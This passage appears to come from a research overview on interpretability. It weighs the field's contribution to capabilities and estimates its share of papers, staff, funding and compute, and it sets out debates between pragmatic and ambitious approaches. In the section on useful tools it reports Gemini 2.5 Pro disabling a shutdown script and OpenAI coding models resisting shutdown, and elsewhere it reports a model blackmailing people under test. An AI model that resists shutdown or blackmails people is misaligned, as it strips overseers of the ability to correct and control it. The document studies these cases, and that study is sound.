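### How much capability research owes to internals

H3 and Mamba show that a finding about internals can contribute to capability research, but not that it contributes much. Mamba reportedly matched transformers twice its size. If the induction-head finding were responsible for all of that gain, it would be worth a doubling in model size, which is a generous upper estimate for this one case. By comparison, GPT-3 (2020) had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 (2019). The estimate leaves out Mamba's greater speed, but it also credits the finding with the effects of hardware work and ideas that came from elsewhere.

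The broader record also suggests that findings about internals have contributed only a little to building better models. Simon and colleagues write that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. Barez and colleagues write that capabilities improved exponentially while understanding of internals lagged behind. Rapid progress evidently did not require that understanding, although it might have been faster with it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a related view, that AI is an engineering field in which concrete results matter more than understanding, and that trying things out currently takes fewer resources than developing theory.

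A commenter on the case study of H3 says that, to their knowledge, no advance credited to interpretability has contributed to state-of-the-art models. This is one person's recollection, and companies do not publish everything they use. Interpretability can also influence design without being credited. An engineer who has learned to think of networks as features and circuits may make better design choices for years without citing a paper. Both sides of this dispute argue mainly from examples. A proper estimate would trace the origin of each improvement that leading models have adopted.

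The past may also be a poor guide to the future, because Goodfire is now trying to use model internals in training. Its hallucination experiment made one kind of reward about 90 times cheaper. That could speed up work on other abilities that are expensive to check, but the evidence so far covers only one task and one model with 12 billion weights.

A small average effect does not settle whether researchers should publish everything they find. The same commenter points out that few proposed improvements of any kind last, so a handful of failures is weak evidence about the next one, and a single lasting success could have a very large effect. The case study's author doubted that H3 and Hyena would bring advanced AI much closer, but still came to take the risks of publication more seriously.

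## How much research goes into internals and how much into capabilities

Nobody tracks how much AI research goes into internals and how much into capabilities. Estimates based on papers, staff, money or computing power differ widely.

### Papers

The most detailed count covers the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then sorted the safety papers into 17 subjects. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers, ahead of alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended), with 457. Interpretability made up 28% of the safety papers and 1.2% of all accepted papers.

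The yearly figures are for safety as a whole:

| Year | Share on safety | Number on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 1.2% is an average over eight years, so it understates the recent share. The conferences accepted only 114 safety papers before 2023, so at least 543 interpretability papers were among the 39,752 papers accepted since then. The share since 2023 is therefore between 1.4%, if all 114 earlier papers were on interpretability, and 1.7%, if none were. This range assumes that the model sorted the papers correctly.

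The model may have mislabelled some papers, and even a small error rate matters when a subject is rare. If it wrongly labelled just 0.5% of the other papers as interpretability, that would account for about 275 of the 657. It could also have missed papers, and the compilers acknowledge that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. Explainable AI is in a different class, along with truthfulness and reliability, so a paper on saliency maps or Shapley values would normally not count as interpretability, and a paper that uses probes to detect false claims might not either.

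The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and work published on company websites. Anthropic published its work on sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet and on circuit tracing on its own site, so two of the best-known results on internals are missing. But companies also keep much of their capability research secret, so both kinds of research are undercounted, and it is hard to say which is undercounted more.

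Not everything outside the safety class is capability research. The general capabilities class holds whatever does not fit the other three, which probably includes proofs about learning algorithms and new medical datasets. It would also include the H3 paper, which started from a finding about internals. The count therefore gives a rough estimate of how much interpretability research appears at these conferences, but not of how much capability research does.

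Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) searched a much larger collection of articles. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety-related articles published between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. In the conference data, the safety share from 2019 to 2023 was 0.9%. The figures are compatible because ETO deliberately used a very broad definition of safety that includes security and related concerns. ETO counted only articles with English titles and abstracts.

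According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, the developers of ETO's classifier labelled its training data approximately, using simple rules such as looking for certain keywords. They kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on a test set, so a single rule could be wrong about a quarter of the time, though combining several rules can cancel out some of their errors.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, has also looked for groups of papers that cite one another. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning. This approach can find papers that never use the word "safety", but a group may also contain papers on other subjects that share the same references. ETO's 2% figure cannot be broken down to show the share for internals, and its data end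 in 2023, just before the steep rise in the conference data.

Counts of what the large AI companies publish don't directly measure how much research they do. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, which a language model classified by title as safety work or not. The safety share fell over time at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The author acknowledges that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more. Blog posts on a company's front page also aren't equivalent to papers in an index. Counting papers also ignores their quality, as a comment on the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* points out, so *Scaling Monosemanticity* would count as much as a short note.

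### People

A 2025 list of organisations shows about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety, twice the estimate for 2022. Ten of the organisations, with 122 staff in total, are listed under interpretability. Anthropic has 40 of these staff, Goodfire 29, the research organisation Transluce 15 and David Bau's university group 12. Six smaller groups have the other 26. Interpretability therefore has about a fifth of technical safety staff, not far from its 28% share of safety papers.

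The agreement is partly luck, because the list puts each organisation into a single category. All 40 people listed at Anthropic count towards interpretability, even those who work on other kinds of safety. None of the 30 at Google DeepMind or the 15 at OpenAI count, although both companies have interpretability teams. The compiler found the organisations partly with an AI research tool and estimated their staff numbers from their websites. One researcher objected that his group had about 18 people in technical safety, not the 10 listed, and that many university researchers do safety research without calling it that. One organisation appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

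Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast in 2025, says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. This is compatible with the figure of 122 if he is also counting students and university researchers outside the listed groups.

Team sizes inside companies are mostly unknown, but Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) puts Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which worked on the audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, at five people. Other teams at Anthropic also study internals, and the five could use tools that larger groups had built.

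There is no matching list of capability researchers, and compiling one would be hard because an engineer who makes training faster helps everyone who trains models, including people who train sparse autoencoders. The 20% is therefore a share of safety staff, and the share of all AI researchers must be much smaller.

### Money and computing power

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that interpretability has received only about $1 million in grants, but about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. In AI governance, by contrast, funding came before publications.

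The $1 million must be far below the total spent. Even at $100,000 a year each, which is surely too low, the 40 people listed at Anthropic would cost $4 million a year, and none of it would appear as a grant. Public money is also easy to miss. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University that lets academics study the internals of large open models. The mismatch of 37 to 1 may mainly reflect that companies and public bodies pay for the research, rather than a lack of money.

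*A Genealogy of AI Safety* also reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, with programmes in the UK, Canada, Australia, the US and the EU, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. Goodfire's $150 million funding round shows how much a single company can change such a total. A company may spend its investment over several years and use part of it for sales or for products that have little to do with understanding networks, so dividing an investment round by a year's research spending would give a meaningless ratio.

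Computing power can be compared more directly, at least for one project. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Creating it took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. The second version, released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, required about 110 petabytes of storage. Storage is a poor guide to computation because researchers can also process activations without saving them.

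The 15% figure is high because Gemma 2 9B was a small model. The same project would equal 0.15% of the training computation for a model that took 100 times as much. A dictionary for that larger model would take more computation to build, since researchers must run the model to collect its activations. Existing projects use less computation than training a model only because they stop far short of the complete dictionary that Templeton and colleagues considered for Claude 3 Sonnet.

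Companies do not publish the share of their research budgets that goes to internals, which would be the most useful figure. OpenAI came closest to a public commitment in 2023, when it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the alignment of highly capable AI. In 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to that amount. The promise also covered more than research on internals, since interpretability was only one of the team's subjects.

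Spending on data centres is public and enormous, so it is tempting to use that instead. Suppose a company builds data centres for $50 billion and they last five years, which makes $10 billion a year. It uses 70% of their capacity to serve customers and 30% for research, and it spends $30 million a year on internals. The company can then truthfully report any of these shares:

- 0.06% of what it spent on data centres
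- 0.3% of their yearly cost
- 1% of its yearly spending on research computing

Only the last figure compares research with research. The first would shrink if the company gained customers and built more data centres to serve them, even if its researchers divided their time as before. The company may rent some of the capacity to other companies. Computing power also understates work on internals, because much of that work uses small models and takes more thought than computation.

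These are the ratios with their main weaknesses:

| Ratio | Date | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability papers to all papers at three conferences | 2019–2026 | 1.2% | Sorted by a language model; no preprints or company posts; explainable AI counted separately |
| The same, recent years only | 2023–2026 | 1.4% to 1.7% | Calculated from yearly totals for safety |
| Safety articles to all AI articles, by ETO's count | 2018–2023 | About 2% | Very broad definition of safety; no figure for internals |
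| Interpretability staff to technical safety staff | 2025 | About 20% | One category per organisation; no capability researchers |
| Attention to interpretability, relative to its grants | Undated | 37 times as high as expected | Omits what companies spend on their own research |
| Gemma Scope's computation to that of training Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | About 15% | One project and one small model |

The ratios measure different things, so averaging them would make no sense. The paper count comes closest to comparing research on internals with AI research in general. By that count, one or two in every hundred AI papers are about internals.

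### When AI agents do the research

All these counts include only people, but AI does a growing share of the research. Cammarata used AI tools to audit thousands of neuron poles, and Google DeepMind's list of the field's successes includes investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out. A team of five with many agents may now do more work than a team of 50 did in 2023.

Capability researchers use agents too, so what matters is which side gains more. If agents take over a fraction $p$ of the work and do it $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

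$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose agents work ten times as fast as people. If they can do 80% of the work on internals, that research becomes 3.6 times as fast. If they can do only half of capability research, it becomes 1.8 times as fast, so the ratio of internals research to capability research roughly doubles. If the percentages were reversed, the ratio would roughly halve. The work left to people limits both speedups, however fast the agents become.

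There are reasons to expect either result. Agents are well suited to studying networks, because the work involves many small, repetitive experiments that require only access to the model. But a capability researcher can often check an agent's work with a benchmark score, while a plausible account of a neuron can be wrong without anyone noticing, as with the Italian places feature that was labelled as researchers' names. If people have to check each explanation, their checking will limit how fast the research can go. Faster capability research also creates more models to study, and an explanation of one may not apply to the next.

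Agents therefore make staff a worse measure of effort and computing power a better one, because every hour of an agent's work uses some.

### The case for spending more

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between understanding models and making them more intelligent. He wanted a check, like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive. He was willing to bet that interpretability research would produce one within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which he considered too soon given how little people understood about how such systems work.

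He asked other companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into interpretability, and encouraged academics and neuroscientists to join. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Governments could help by requiring companies to disclose how they test models. They could also restrict chip exports to China, so that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to catch up on interpretability.

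Amodei's dates make his case more urgent but also harder to make. If powerful systems were two years away and a reliable scan five, which is his most optimistic estimate for the scan, the research would have to go two and a half times as fast to finish in time. Few fields speed up in proportion to their budgets, because new researchers need training and some experiments depend on the results of others. Amodei argues that success is not all or nothing, because every advance makes some problems easier to diagnose. That is a good reason to spend more, but it supports work on partial tools as much as work on a complete scan.

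Amodei also runs Anthropic, which he says will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, particularly where customers need explanations of decisions. He tells competitors who dislike this to invest more themselves. His commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from people who have no product to sell, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

### The case for spending less on circuits

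A month later, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that over a decade of research and many millions of dollars had produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. They want to scale the field down and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

They compare networks to the weather. Meteorologists predict a storm without following every molecule, because in a system with so many weakly connected parts the useful regularities appear at a higher level. They also point out that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If that explanation were complete, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. If it is incomplete, it mostly leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous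 ones.

In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, researchers spent months finding the parts involved in a single task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one collection of sentences but responded to something else in another.

The argument about size is strongest against attempts to explain a large model completely. Someone who wants to know why Haiku answered 95 does not need an account of how it writes poetry. Some behaviours also have shorter explanations than others, and the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition replaces a small network almost entirely. Christopher Potts of Stanford adds in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so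 they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on explaining. But biologists have had centuries, and they rely on many partial explanations.

The record has also changed since May 2025, and "roughly nonexistent" no longer describes it. Anthropic has found faulty training data through descriptions of activations, and suppressing a model's awareness that it was being tested revealed blackmail that ordinary tests had missed. These successes are modest, and most come from the company that developed the methods.

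Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. This is also research on internals, so a funder who followed their advice might spend as much on internals as before, but less of it on circuits.

### Useful tools or full understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved in a similar direction by the end of 2025. The team used to aim at reverse-engineering whole networks, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* it explains that it now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It judges each method by whether it helps with a concrete "proxy task", such as finding an objective that other researchers have hidden in a model. Partly because of its own disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, the team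 concluded that they were useful for discovery, but not useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

One of its examples involved no internals at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that was going to shut down before it had finished, and sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning first, which suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions came first. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. They had no reason to start with anything more expensive. (Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so confusion doesn't explain every case.)

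The team advises researchers to try such simple methods first and develop complicated ones only when those fail. It also advises them to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before checking whether it has led anywhere. It says full reverse-engineering should be one approach among several, but it is less sure that too many people are pursuing it. Its impression is that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven basic science, though it finds it hard to judge how many people work on reverse-engineering itself.

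*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, appeared four days after the DeepMind post. It compares using simple methods to looking for a bug with print statements. Each statement gives a little information, and together they can suggest a false explanation. A debugger, which shows the whole state of the program, may reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. The author also argues that full understanding would last longer, because a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working on the next generation of models without warning.

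The author argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its explanation and measure how much worse the model performs, or check whether a circuit is sufficient on its own. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. A circuit found in 2022 for one simple behaviour in a language model contained more than two dozen attention heads. The sparse models need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a head has 64 channels) for behaviours of similar complexity. The author admits that the comparison is imperfect because the newer circuits come from models trained to be simple. The next target is an equally readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

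A critic replied under the post that no one could hold all the details of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines the answer. The critic saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to be more reliable than simple methods, but still wanted the research to continue, partly because its results are more likely to apply to very different future AI systems.

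Others object to choosing research by its expected use. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, let alone within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply from 2026, also raises concerns about judging the work by how well it does on a chosen task. Another commenter answers that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team accepts that the most important discoveries may come from undirected work and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

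The team acknowledges a weakness in proxy tasks. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and miss every lie that matters. The tests in *An Ambitious Vision* could have the same weakness, since a circuit can be necessary and sufficient on the available prompts and still fail on others. The two camps disagree more about how long to wait for a useful result than about whether to measure. If dangerous systems are a few years away, a simple probe that works now is more useful than a theory that arrives in 2040, but if they are 20 years away, a theory that still holds after several changes of design could be much more useful than the probe.

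### What a small share can show

The share of research that goes to internals doesn't show whether they get too little. That depends on how much good the next researcher or the next million dollars would do there compared with capability research. An airline, for example, spends far more on fuel than on inspecting its engines, but this isn't evidence that it inspects them too little, because inspections are cheap and a second one on the same day would rarely find anything.

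A simple model makes this precise. Let $x$ be the share of resources that goes to internals and $1-x$ the share that goes to capabilities, and suppose that both have diminishing returns, so that their total value is

$$V = a \ln x + b \ln(1-x).$$

The best split is the one where moving a little more in either direction gains nothing. That requires $a/x = b/(1-x)$, or

$$x = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 99, the best share is 1%, and the measured share of 1.2% of conference papers would be slightly too high. If $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 90, the best share is 10%, and 1.2% would be far too low. Amodei and his critics disagree about $a$, and counting papers cannot settle their disagreement.

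Companies' incentives give a better reason to think research on internals is underfunded than its share of research does. A company that publishes a method for detecting deception pays the whole cost, while its competitors and the public get much of the benefit, so it has reason to spend less than would be best for everyone. It has more reason to spend on improving its model, because it can sell the result. This difference would exist whether internals received 1% of research or 30%, though it applies less to findings that a company can keep and sell, as Goodfire hopes to do. It also doesn't show which research on internals deserves the money. If DeepMind is right about sparse autoencoders, the field could have spent too much on that one method and too little on internals as a whole.

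A funder could test this more directly. It could give several teams the same kind of model with a hidden objective, and vary each team's size, its computing power, and whether the additional people study internals or only test behaviour. If larger teams found many more of the objectives, and the teams with access to internals gained the most, that would be a much better reason to spend more on internals than any of the ratios. The result's relevance would still depend on how closely planted objectives resemble the ones that arise by accident.
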